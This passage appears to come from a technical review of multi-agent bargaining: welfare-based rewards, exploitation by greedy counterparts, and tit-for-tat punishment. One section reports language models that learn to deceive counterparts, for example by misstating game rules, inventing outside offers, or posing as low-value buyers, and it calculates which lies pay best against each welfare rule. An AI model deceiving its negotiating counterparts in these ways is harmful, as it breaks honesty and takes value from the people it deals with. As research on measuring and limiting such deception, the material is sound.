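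These figures apply when the agent answers a visible demand. When both sides claim at once, an agent that gives way by claiming 0.1 leaves 0.4 of the surplus unclaimed if the counterpart claims only 0.5, which lowers the sum. A sum-trained agent choosing between claims of 0.1 and 0.5 should claim 0.5 if it is more than 71 percent sure that the counterpart will claim 0.5 rather than 0.9. The threshold for a selfish agent is only 20 percent, and the thresholds for the other rewards fall in between, in the same order as before.

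The size of the loss also affects how fast an agent learns to concede, because larger gaps in reward produce larger changes in the policy. For example, an agent that faces repeated demands for 0.9 might try claiming both 0.1 and 0.5. Once rewards are divided by their value at an even split, the two claims differ in reward by 0.2 for a selfish agent and by 1 for a sum-trained one. At the same learning rate, the sum-trained agent therefore shifts towards 0.1 five times as fast. If the counterpart is still learning too, the side that concedes sooner gets the smaller share, and training on the sum makes an agent concede quickly.

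Different rewards can lead to different results even against a frozen greedy counterpart, if its claims vary. Suppose its claim is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1, with the average still 0.9. A selfish agent claims 0.1, gets a deal in half the games and averages 0.05. Agents trained on the product or the minimum do almost exactly the same. A sum-trained agent, or one with any α of 1/6 or more, claims 0 and earns nothing. The counterpart averages 0.9 against these agents and 0.425 against the selfish agent.

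### Selfish agents among prosocial ones

Cao and colleagues trained pairs of selfish agents and pairs of prosocial agents on an item-division game, rewarding each prosocial agent with the sum of both agents' rewards. They ran 20 training runs per setting, each with 500,000 batches of 128 games, and scored each pair by its total reward as a fraction of the highest possible total.

When the agents could send each other messages but not see each other's proposals, prosocial pairs reached 99 percent of the maximum and selfish pairs 75 percent. With no communication at all, the figures were 95 and 77 percent.

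In the messages-only setting, one of the two selfish agents took everything, and which one varied at random. This should yield roughly 73 percent of the maximum, close to the 75 percent they scored, because a unit of any item is worth 5 points on average to a given player and about 6.8 to whichever player values it more.

Selfish agents negotiated better when they could see each other's proposals, and each got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. Their opening demands were 0.24 and 0.18 above what they finally received, so both had learned to make concessions.

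Cao and colleagues then trained one agent against randomly chosen members of a community of ten, who kept learning too. Either one or five members were prosocial and the rest selfish. In some runs the agent could see a name tag for each member. After training, they tested the agent only against the prosocial members. The table gives the share of the pool's value that a selfish agent obtained against them, first for games where it moved first, then for games where it moved second.

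| Prosocial members | Name tags | Proposals visible | Messages only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | No | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 1.0 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
| 1 of 10 | Yes | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 1.0 | 0.97 / 1.0 |
| 5 of 10 | No | 0.82 / 0.88 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.98 / 0.88 |
| 5 of 10 | Yes | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |

A score of 1.0 means that the selfish agent took every item it valued, so the prosocial agent could get only items worth nothing to its opponent. Since values run from 0 to 10, about one item type in eleven is worthless to the opponent. Even the lowest score in the table, 0.76, is far above the roughly half that selfish agents got from each other when they could see proposals.

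The prosocial members trained only against this selfish agent, so they could have learned to resist it, but they learned to concede. The losses from a breakdown predict this, because a prosocial agent that refuses a greedy proposal loses credit for the opponent's points as well as its own.

Name tags helped the selfish agent most when it could see proposals. Without name tags, it had to treat every member as possibly selfish, and a proposal that takes everything from a selfish partner will probably fail. With them, its share rose from about 0.8 to 0.95 or more. Cao and colleagues found that the network's internal representations of the names clustered by reward type. Nobody had told the agent which members were prosocial, so it had learned this from how they played. An owner can't assume that a generous agent will go unrecognized by counterparts that meet it repeatedly.

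Neither damage measure can be calculated from this experiment, because Cao and colleagues report the selfish agent's points but not what the prosocial members kept. They also didn't test the selfish agent against the selfish members. Sunder and colleagues reported both sides' scores in their contract game, where the selfish agent beat its prosocial partner by a smaller margin, 0.73 to 0.55.

### Greedy language models

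Piche and colleagues provide the figures for both measures. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on Trust-and-Split, rewarding each agent either with its own points or with the sum of both agents' points. They repeated the training from eight random starting points and had the finished agents play 256 games for each.

The agents rewarded with their own points became greedy. They truthfully told each other which hand they held but still claimed all ten coins. This happened with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The Qwen models cooperated somewhat more at first and then became greedy, while the others started poorly and became greedy without first cooperating more.

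| Pair in Trust-and-Split | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward and summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Summed reward and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |

The sum-trained agent's exploitation loss is 49.9 − 17.5 = 32.4 points a round, and its selfish shortfall is 27.5 − 17.5 = 10 points. Even a greedy agent gets only 27.5 points against another greedy agent, so about two thirds of the loss would have happened to any agent facing this counterpart.

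The greedy agent gets 50.6 points, only 0.7 more than it would have got as one of two cooperators. The other side loses more than 40 points for every point the greedy agent gains.

The rules of the game explain most of this. A greedy agent already gets all the coins when it holds the winning hand, because a cooperative partner gives them up. It can gain extra coins by being greedy only when it holds the losing hand, where each coin is worth 1 point to it and 10 to its partner. Even if the partner always gave up every coin, the greedy agent would average 55 points, just 5 more than under full cooperation.

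The reward alone can't account for the whole shortfall of 10 points. An agent that maximised the sum perfectly against a greedy counterpart would claim all ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one. The proportional rule would give it half the coins in the rounds where it held the winning hand, so it would average 25 points. That is 2.5 less than a greedy agent would get, and 7.5 more than the sum-trained agents got.

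If the greedy agent always claimed everything and the hands were evenly distributed, the two averages imply that the sum-trained agent got about 3.4 coins when it held the winning hand, instead of 5, and about half a coin when it held the losing one. It must then have claimed too little in many of the rounds where claiming everything would have earned its owner more and raised its reward. It had trained only with copies of itself, which never contested the coins, so it had no practice with a partner that did. The averages don't show whether the greedy agent talked it out of its claim or it misread the round.

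This suggests that much of the shortfall could disappear without changing the reward if the sum-trained agents also trained against greedy partners. Piche and colleagues didn't try this. They changed the learning rule instead, using a method called Advantage Alignment, and the resulting agents got 26.2 points against greedy partners.

How much of a loss is wasted and how much goes to the counterpart depends on the game. Piche and colleagues used scripted players in the companion game, Split No-Comm. The cooperator claims all of an item it values more than its partner does, none of an item its partner values more, and half when the values are equal. The greedy player claims everything. When the two played each other, the cooperator got 68.3 points a round and the greedy player got 141.7. Two greedy players got 82.5 each.

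Two cooperators would average 127.5 each under the rules. Exploitation loss is therefore 59.2 and the selfish shortfall 14.2. The greedy player gains 14.2 points over mutual cooperation, about 11 percent, compared with little more than 1 percent in Trust-and-Split. Most of the difference comes from items that both players value equally. The cooperator claims half of them, the greedy player claims all, and the proportional rule awards two thirds to the greedy player, whose gain on these items equals the cooperator's loss.

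In both games, the sum-trained agent loses because it gives coins to a partner who values them more, and the partner does not do the same in return. In the demand game it concedes because it risks losing the whole surplus, but that risk is absent here because neither game allows a breakdown.

Selfish training doesn't always reduce the total value of a deal. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models as sellers. At 12 and 31 billion parameters, 75 to 81 percent of the seller's gain came from terms on a continuous scale, where one side's gain is usually the other's loss. At the lower of two learning rates, the buyer lost 88 and 93 percent as much as the seller gained, and the total value hardly changed. At three times that rate, the buyer lost about half as much as the seller gained, and the total value rose. These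 figures cover only scenarios in which both sellers being compared closed a deal, so they exclude any change in how often talks failed.

### Agents that score deals by the product

The experiments so far tested the sum as a reward. The best evidence on the Nash product comes from the search-based agents in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*. They played much the same 10-point game as the agents of Chawla and colleagues, but they exchanged proposals instead of typed messages and had a limit of ten turns.

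The researchers picked five agents based on games the agents played against each other. Four are search-based agents described earlier: the two most competitive and the two that scored positions by the product, which the researchers labelled "cooperative" and "fair". The fifth is an ordinary reinforcement learner trained on its own points in self-play, without search.

The table shows how some of them did against each other. Each cell gives the row agent's points and, in brackets, its counterpart's.

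| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against the self-play learner | Against competitive agent 1 (inequity aversion) | Against competitive agent 2 (own points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative (product) | 6.67 (6.67) | 5.63 (7.05) | 4.43 (7.19) | 4.32 (6.84) |
| Fair (product) | 6.52 (6.52) | 5.47 (6.96) | 4.43 (6.70) | 4.19 (6.86) |
| Self-play learner (own points) | 4.85 (4.85) | 4.85 (4.85) | 4.98 (3.75) | 5.02 (3.20) |

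The cooperative agent's exploitation loss was 2.24 points against the first competitive agent and 2.35 against the second, about a third of what it earned with a copy of itself. The competitive agents earned only 0.52 and 0.17 points more than the cooperative agent did with its copy, so, as in Trust-and-Split, the agent that pushed harder gained much less than its partner lost.

The selfish shortfall was smaller. With the self-play learner as the selfish agent, the cooperative agent scored 0.55 points less than the selfish agent against the first competitive agent and 0.70 less against the second. Against the self-play learner, the cooperative agent scored more than the selfish agent did (5.63 compared with 4.85) because it reached better deals by accepting a smaller share. Two self-play learners together scored fewer than 10 points, while two cooperative agents scored more than 13, probably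 because the self-play learners often failed to agree or settled on poor divisions.

Across all five opponents, including a copy of itself, the self-play learner averaged 5.77 points a game, the cooperative agent 5.54, and the other three between 5.44 and 5.45. The product-scoring agents lost many points to competitive ones but recovered nearly all of them when playing each other. These averages weight all opponents equally, and an owner who expects mostly competitive counterparts would weight them differently.

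The researchers also had 129 people play one game against each agent, for 10 cents a point. People who played each other averaged 6.93 points.

| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play learner | 6.50 | 5.86 |
| Competitive agent 1 | 5.49 | 5.14 |
| Competitive agent 2 | 5.54 | 6.00 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 | 6.71 |
| Fair | 5.98 | 7.39 |

People didn't exploit the product-scoring agents badly. The cooperative and fair agents each got half a point less than in self-play. Both earned more than the two competitive agents and less than the self-play learner. The self-play learner took the most and left people with about a point less than they got from each other. Each average has a margin of error of roughly half a point, so most of these gaps may be due to chance. The fair agent's generosity is clearer, since it gave people 1.4 points more than it kept, and more than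 they got from other people.

The results probably overstate how well the tougher agents did. Each game had a limit of 120 seconds, and the researchers excluded games that ran out of time before a deal or the last turn. That removed 15 percent of the games against agents, compared with 6 percent of those between people. If stubborn bargaining caused many of these timeouts, the excluded games would have earned the agent nothing. When Chawla and colleagues counted failed conversations as zero, walkaways erased the selfish agents' lead over the fair ones.

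## Counterparts that misstate their own values

An agent trained on a welfare function has to account for how much the other side values a deal, while an agent rewarded with its own payoff only has to account for what the other side will accept. A counterpart can therefore gain an advantage over the welfare-trained agent by lying about how much it values the items, as well as by demanding more.

During training, the simulator has both players' values, so it can compute the sum, product or minimum of their payoffs exactly. Piche and colleagues note that their main training method needs the other agent's rewards, but the finished model receives only its own hand, the messages and the results of earlier rounds. It has to infer its partner's payoff from what the partner says and does.

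Self-play on a shared reward also trains an agent to believe its partner. When both agents receive the sum of their rewards, neither gains by misleading the other, because a false report can only send coins to the player who values them less. The summed-reward agents in Trust-and-Split could hardly have come so close to the maximum without reporting their hands truthfully and relying on each other's reports. If such an agent holds the winning hand but gives all ten coins to a counterpart that falsely claims to hold it, the liar gains 10 points and the agent loses 100.

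### The lies that pay

Suppose A and B divide 10 units, each worth 1 to both players, and both get zero without a deal. A's agent believes whatever B says about his values and picks the split with the highest welfare. If B is honest, maximizing the product or the minimum of the two payoffs gives each player 5 units, while the sum is the same for every split.

| A's training reward | B's false claim | Units B gets |
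|---|---|---|
| Sum | A unit is worth 2 to him | 10 |
| Minimum | A unit is worth 0.5 to him | 6.67 |
| Minimum | A unit is worth 0.1 to him | 9.09 |
| Product | A unit is worth any other amount to him | 5 |
| Product or minimum | Failing to agree is worth 4 to him | 7 |
| Product or minimum | Failing to agree is worth 8 to him | 9 |

Under the sum, B needs only a small lie, because claiming a value of 1.01 also gets him everything. Under the minimum, he has to claim that he hardly values the units, so that it takes more of them to bring him level with A. Under the product, rescaling his values still changes nothing, but claiming a fallback of d gets him (10 + d)/2 units.

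If A misstates his fallback too, maximizing the product gives B 5 units plus half the amount by which his claimed fallback exceeds A's. There is no deal if the claims add up to more than 10, so B does best by claiming just under 10 minus A's claim, and he then gets almost exactly the fallback he claimed. The players are again in a demand game, except that they claim fallbacks instead of shares.

Lies about the value of a unit don't affect a selfish agent, but lies about the counterpart's fallback do. If a selfish agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and believes that B can get 4 elsewhere, it has to offer B about 4 units instead of almost none.

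A prosocial weight only means that B has to tell a bigger lie. At α = 0.25, where the agent's exchange rate is 3 to 1, B gets everything by claiming a value above 3. Inequity aversion does better. With b = 0.75, an agent that divides the units itself gives them up until the reported payoffs are equal, but only if B claims a value above 1/3. Below that, giving away a unit reduces the gap too little to be worth it, and the agent keeps everything. B's best lie is therefore a value just above 1/3, which gets him 7.5 units. An agent that maximizes the minimum payoff has no such threshold, so B can get more units by claiming an even lower value.

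### Several kinds of item

A counterpart can exploit an agent that maximizes the product of their points by lying about its relative values. Suppose A and B divide ten hats and ten books, which they can split into fractions. A hat is worth 3 points to A and 1 to B, and a book is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. If both are honest, the product is highest when A gets all the hats and B gets all the books, which gives them 30 points each.

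Now B claims that a hat is worth 5 to him and a book 3. A still seems to care relatively more about hats, so B keeps all the books, but each hat B gives up now seems a larger loss to him. If B gets h hats, the product of the reported payoffs is 3(10 − h) × (30 + 5h), which is highest at h = 2. B's true payoff rises to 32 and A's falls to 24.

B does best by claiming to like hats almost as much, relative to books, as A does. He then gets about 3.3 hats, for a total payoff of 33.3, and A gets 20. If he overshoots and claims that a hat is worth four times as much as a book, he appears to care more about hats than A does. Maximizing the product then gives him 6.67 hats and no books, a share worth only 6.67 to him. B therefore needs a good idea of A's values to lie well.

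A's 20 points are exactly half of what all the items are worth to him, and B can't push him lower by lying about item values. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, proves the general rule, which he credits to the economist Joel Sobel. With fallbacks of zero, the split that maximizes the product always gives each player at least half of the value he reports for the whole pool, so an honest player gets at least half of its true value to him. In a two-player game, a liar can at most double his payoff, because honesty would have earned him at least half of the pool's value and no lie can earn him more than all of it. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) cites the same factor-of-two limit for markets with more buyers.

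*Deal or No Deal?* (2017) describes negotiating models that were trained to maximise their own points and learned a version of this trick without being taught it. They claimed to want an item that was worth nothing to them, then later gave it up as a compromise.

### When both sides misreport

Economists have studied bargaining rules when every player lies about their values. They treat each player's report as a move in a game, apply the rule to the reports and look for equilibria.

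*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies the simplest case, a single divisible good split under the Nash product. Everybody wants more of the good, so the only thing an agent can misstate is how fast its value diminishes. In the earlier example, where only B valued each extra bit less than the last, the product gave her a third. She gets more by claiming that every unit is worth the same to her, because the rule then guarantees her half the reported value of the whole, which is half the units. The same claim is best for A whatever B says, so both make it and the good is divided equally, as Kıbrıs (2002) summarises the result in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*.

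Lying therefore leads back to an equal split, but only under two conditions. The fallbacks must be known, or the players go back to inflating them, and neither player may report a taste for risk by claiming that later units are worth more than earlier ones. Gómez argues that the second condition makes sense if an arbitrator collects the reports, but that without one a liar has no reason to respect it. He drops it and adds a rule that a coin toss decides who gets everything if the reports imply that some gamble would be better for both players than a division they could choose. In his example, which is equivalent to A and B with their roles swapped, the more risk-averse player gets a third under honest reports and half under restricted lies. With unrestricted lies, any share between a quarter and a half can be an equilibrium. If one player can commit to a report before the other, that player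 chooses the share within this range.

With several goods, the players can also lie about which goods they prefer, and no single report is best against everything the other might say. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered a market in which both players start with equal incomes and trade according to their true values. He proved that any outcome of this market is also an equilibrium of the reporting game, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. In the hat example, each player would start with five hats and five books. At equal prices, A would trade his books for B's hats, and both would end with 30 points.

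In the equilibrium that supports this trade, both players claim that a hat and a book are worth the same. Every division that gives each of them ten items then has the same reported product, and Sobel's game lets the players propose how to break the tie. B can't gain by changing his report, because A is guaranteed half of the reported value, which is ten items, and the best ten that B can be left with are the books.

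Two players who both lie about their values can therefore reach exactly the same split as two honest players. But this result is less reassuring than Crawford and Varian's. Kıbrıs shows that the equilibria always match market outcomes when both players report constant values per item, and other equilibria exist. The theorem does not show that two learning agents would find the equilibrium that matches honest play. It also does not apply when an honest agent faces a liar, which is the position of an agent trained on true values from a simulator.

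### Language models that lie, and language models that believe

Piche and colleagues trained a small model to play Trust-and-Split for its own points against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept frozen and ran with low reasoning effort. The small model did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit its opponent, and the gap kept widening. These results are averaged over three training runs.

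Sometimes the small model lied about the rules. In the researchers' illustration, GPT-OSS-120B holds rock and the small model holds scissors, and both hands are known. The small model claims that scissors beat rock, so the coins are worth more to it and its opponent should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such proposals. In the conversation Piche and colleagues include, it reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether the claim was true. A single run against another OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, had the same outcome after about 150 steps.

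The selfish copies described earlier told the truth about their hands, but lying would have gained them little against a partner that claimed every coin anyway. A lie helps only when the listener acts on it, so agents trained to give weight to their partner's payoff are natural targets. However, the experiment shows only how much a cooperator loses by believing lies. It doesn't show how much an agent would lose after training on a particular welfare reward, because GPT-OSS-120B had not been trained on one in this game.

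An agent that readily believes its counterpart doesn't always lose money. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of language models haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum, and in some games one side also knew the other's limit. A separate model rated honesty from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying. The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3, which means they mostly made misleading claims that were technically true.

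The misleading claims didn't help. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58 to 70 percent of the surplus, and when only the buyer knew them, the seller took 62 to 68 percent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side opened with an extreme price because it didn't know how far it could go, and the informed side drifted towards that price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) similarly found that, in negotiations over several contract terms, models identified their partner's preferences correctly but didn't reliably profit from them, and that the first concrete numbers in the conversation strongly influenced the outcome.

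Miceli-Barone and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on its own profit against a frozen partner. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45 percent of the surplus, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. A trained seller's rating fell by up to 0.72. With one of two learning algorithms, the average price ended up higher than the goods were worth to the buyer. The buyer knew its own limit and agreed anyway, so this loss isn't really a case of deception about values.

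Models also tell the lies that work against the product and the minimum. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found some models claiming a false fallback by inventing alternative offers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, buyers with a high value for the goods imitated low-value buyers in 13.8 percent of their turns on average, to keep the seller from taking their surplus. Low-value buyers imitated high-value buyers in 1.3 percent of theirs. Most of the high-value buyers' behaviour still revealed their type, since they opened by asking for 78 units on average, compared with 42 for low-value buyers.

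### Checks on what a counterpart claims

Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round, so a player that lies about its hand is found out at once. That helps only if the listener behaves differently in later rounds, and it can't help in the last one. It didn't help GPT-OSS-120B, which had all the information it needed to see through the lie about scissors. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between knowing and acting in five-party negotiations where one party secretly wanted the talks to fail. The other models identified that party within a few games, but their trust scores improved agreement rates, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the instructions explained how to use the scores.

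Outside a simulator, an agent usually isn't told its counterpart's true values. It could try to infer them from the counterpart's choices, but a choice is only informative if the counterpart gives something up by making it. A counterpart that refuses an offer to seem less eager loses little if another offer will follow. Choices among goods also can't show whether a unit is worth 1 or 2 to B, but offers of money can. If B claims a value of 2, A can offer to sell B units at 1.5 each, which an honest B would buy and a lying B would not. If B claims 0.5, A can offer to buy B's units at 0.75.

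Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, analyse a rule called Trading Post, under which players don't report their values. Each player gets an equal budget that is worthless outside the game, spreads it over the items, and receives a share of each item in proportion to what he spent on it. In the hat example, A's best plan is to put three quarters of his budget on hats, and B's is to put three quarters on books. Each gets 7.5 units of his favourite and 2.5 of the other, for 25 points. That is 5 less than if both reported honestly, but an honest A gets only 20 against the best liar. Brânzei and colleagues prove that, if additional goods don't become more valuable as a player gets more of them, the geometric mean of the payoffs in equilibrium is at least half of the best possible. The proportional rule in Trust-and-Split sets no such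 budget, so a player loses nothing by claiming everything.

Another rule they discuss makes honesty the best policy by leaving some of the goods unallocated, which two owners with a surplus to divide may not like. Either rule needs both sides' consent, so an owner can't impose it by training one agent. Training a model not to lie has the same limit, because the listener's owner doesn't control the speaker. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) penalized a speaker during training for how far its messages moved a listener's beliefs from the truth, which cut deception by 77.6 percent compared with other instruction-tuned models.

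An owner can more easily limit what its own agent reveals and how much detail it asks for. In the hat example, suppose the players report only which item they prefer. Each kind of item goes to the player who ranks it higher, and they halve everything if their rankings agree. Honest players get 30 each. If B tells the only lie available to him, that he prefers hats, he gets 20. But rankings don't show how strongly each player prefers an item. If hats were worth 3 to A and 1.1 to B, and books 1 to both, the players would halve everything and miss a trade that would benefit both.

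*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models that each sought their own gain. Pairs of the same model traded two resources, and the experimenters told each agent either which resource the other preferred or exactly how much the other valued each. GPT-6 Sol pairs achieved 97.7 percent of the maximum total gain when told only the preference, and 90.8 percent when told exact values. With exact values, some models, including GPT-6 Sol, also made more counteroffers that raised their own gain while shrinking the total. But Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1 to 85.6 percent, so the better policy depends on the model. The experimenters always gave true information. An agent that gets exact values from its counterpart also risks being lied to, and a model like GPT-6 Sol would take that risk for information that makes its deals worse even when true.

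## Adding punishment and reciprocity to a welfare reward

An agent trained on the sum of both payoffs keeps giving coins to a greedy counterpart, however rarely the counterpart gives coins in return. If the two play many rounds, the agent could instead cooperate only while its partner does. The classic strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move.

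Copying the other player's moves doesn't work in an item-division game, because no move always counts as defection. In Trust-and-Split, claiming all ten coins is cooperative for a player with the winning hand and greedy for a player with the losing one.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version that judges a move by what it does to payoffs. The designer first trains two policies in self-play. In one round of training both agents receive the sum of their payoffs, which produces a cooperative policy. In the other each agent receives only its own payoff, which produces a selfish policy that later serves as the punishment. When the finished agent meets a partner, it combines the two:

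1. It begins with the cooperative policy.
2. After each of the partner's moves, it estimates how much the partner gained by making that move instead of the one the cooperative policy would have made, assuming that both cooperate from then on. It does this by simulating the game many times from each of the two moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich call the difference a debit.
3. It adds up the debits, and keeps cooperating while the total is below a threshold.
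4. When the total crosses the threshold, it plays the selfish policy for k turns. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than it gained, by a factor that the designer sets. Then it clears the total and cooperates again.

In Trust-and-Split, a partner that holds the losing hand and claims ten coins instead of none gets five under the proportional rule. The partner gains 5 points and the agent loses 50. In a round of punishment, when both are greedy, the partner earns 27.5 points on average instead of 50, so it loses 22.5 points, more than four times what it gained by claiming the coins.

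Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating with such an agent if, at every point in the game, continued cooperation is worth enough more to the partner than mutual greed. The margin must exceed the largest gain available from a single move divided by the discount factor, the weight a player gives to the next turn relative to this one. The condition fails near a known last round, because no punishment can follow.

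The agent was tested in Coins, a grid game in which a player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The selfish shortfall in the table is calculated from the points two selfish agents earned against each other.

| Agent | Points against a copy of itself | Points against a selfish agent | Selfish agent's points | Selfish shortfall |
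|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −56 | 109 | 58 |
| Tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 32 | 16 |
| Selfish | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat kept most of the gains from cooperation and cut the shortfall against a selfish agent by almost three quarters. The rest of the shortfall remains because the agent goes back to cooperating after each punishment, and the selfish agent takes its coins again. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest lengthening the punishment each time.

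A partner that always cooperated with the tit-for-tat agent earned 65 points, twice what the selfish agent got. When Lerer and Peysakhovich froze the tit-for-tat agent and trained a new selfish learner against it, the learner learned to cooperate, and both earned more than two selfish agents would have. The same kind of learner exploited the agent that always cooperated.

The agent also needs to tolerate harmless differences in play. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried an agent that switches permanently to the selfish policy once its partner makes any move that the cooperative policy would not have made. It earned only 2 points against a copy of itself, because two cooperators can take different routes to the same coins. The debit averages zero for such differences. A higher threshold makes false alarms even rarer, but it also lets a partner take more before the agent punishes it.

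The proof assumes that every cooperative policy divides the total in the same way. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that if there are several ways to divide it, the agents also have to settle on one. The paper leaves open how they would do this, which is most of the problem in bargaining.

### Tit-for-tat with any welfare function

Stastny and colleagues adapted the method by letting the designer train the cooperative policy on any welfare function. They also made the punishment harsher by replacing the selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's payoff. They dropped the long simulations from the debit because these were noisy enough to make agents punish partners that had not defected. The debit now compares only the immediate rewards of the two moves.

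Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on two functions, the sum of payoffs and that sum minus a penalty for unequal payoffs. They chose these partly for convenience. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, they explain that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise both directly, which is harder with functions such as the product.

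The experiments cover two social dilemmas, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, where the players agree on what cooperation looks like. They also cover two games described earlier where the players can disagree about it. These are the game of the two concerts, repeated many times, and the asymmetric Coin Game, where the sum favours one player.

Agents from separate training runs cooperated with each other in the social dilemmas. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if their welfare functions were the same, and much worse if they were different. The draft gives the average payoffs per round for the concert game over 40 training runs.

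| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum and sum, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Sum and sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Inequality penalty on both sides, trained together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Inequality penalty on both sides, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum against inequality penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last pair earned nothing because each agent kept going to the concert its own function ranks highest. Neither punished the other, because an agent that goes to the wrong concert gets zero, so its debit is never positive and the switch never triggers. The repeated demand game would work the same way. If an agent claims 0.5 and its partner claims 0.9, the partner gains nothing, and the agent keeps claiming 0.5. Tit-for-tat therefore adds little there beyond a refusal to give way. It matters more in games like Trust-and-Split, where a greedy claim brings an immediate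 gain.

In the asymmetric Coin Game, the switch sometimes made the agents punish a disadvantaged partner that was following an impartial welfare function. The partner had taken a coin to make up for its smaller share, and the agents classified this as defection.

Other details suggest that real pairs would do worse than these. Stastny and colleagues picked the training settings that gave the best results in self-play. In the concert game, they also discarded runs in which agents trained on the sum of their payoffs settled on payoffs of 2 and 2 instead of 4 and 1. Those runs are a rare experimental case of learners that share a reward and still settle on an outcome that gives them less of it. The agents also know each other's payoffs, both in training and in play. An agent that had to rely on its partner's reports would use them to compute the debit, so a partner could escape punishment by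 understating its gains.

Agents can have the same problem without a welfare function. Stastny and colleagues also tested LOLA, a learning rule that trains each agent on its own payoff but accounts for how its changes will affect the partner's next update. In the concert game, pairs trained together ended up near one of three outcomes, with payoffs of 4 and 1, 3 and 1.5, or 2 and 2. When players from different runs were paired, they had often learned to enforce different outcomes, and average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 to 1.30 and 0.70.

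### Accepting more than one welfare function

Stastny and colleagues then gave the agent a set of welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set. If it detects that its partner is following a different function, it picks again at random from its set. If it detects a defection, it punishes as before. Two such agents failed to coordinate in the concert game only when their sets had no function in common. Cooperation also improved significantly in the asymmetric Coin Game when at least one agent could switch functions.

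But a flexible agent gives its partner a reason to be inflexible. The draft analyzes this for a simpler procedure, in which both agents announce the welfare functions they accept and pick one at random from those on both lists. The table shows the payoffs in the concert game. Player 1 does better under the sum of payoffs, and player 2 does better under the inequality penalty.

| | Player 2 accepts only the inequality penalty | Player 2 accepts both |
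|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only the sum** | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts both** | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

If player 2 accepts both functions, player 1 gets 4 by insisting on the sum and 3 by being flexible. If player 1 accepts both, player 2 gets 2 by insisting and 1.5 by being flexible. If both insist, they get nothing. This is the demand game with two possible claims, except that the players claim welfare functions. Either player does better by insisting if he thinks the chance that the other will insist is below one third. If both insist exactly a third of the time, they fail to agree in one game out of nine and average 2.67 and 1.33, less than the 3 and 1.5 they would get by always being flexible.

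Stastny and colleagues argue that neither side is worse off when an agent replaces a single welfare function with a set that contains it. This is true if the partner accepts only one function, but if the partner accepts several, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3.

The two measures of damage also differ in these payoffs. A flexible player 1 gets 3 against a flexible partner and 2 against one that insists on the inequality penalty, so its exploitation loss is 1. But an agent that insisted on the sum would get 0 against that insistent partner. Flexibility is therefore the right response to a partner that will never give way, though it can lose payoff against one that might have.

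Stastny and colleagues show that the trade-off is general. Suppose two welfare functions pick different outcomes, both equilibria, and each player plays its part in the outcome it prefers. Then neither player gets more than it would have got by giving in. If player 1 did get more, it could gain by abandoning its part in the outcome player 2 prefers, so that outcome would not be an equilibrium. An agent that adapts lets its partner get more than it would by giving in, which gives a partner that would have settled for the agent's preferred outcome a reason to hold out.

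Permanent punishment makes a disagreement over welfare functions worse. Stastny and colleagues construct agents that play a repeated game. Each agent follows its own welfare function until its partner departs from it, and from then on keeps the partner's payoff as low as it can. When two such agents follow different welfare functions, one eventually treats play that is fair by the other's function as a breach and starts punishing. The other then punishes in return, and from that point neither gets more than the lowest payoff the other can hold it to.

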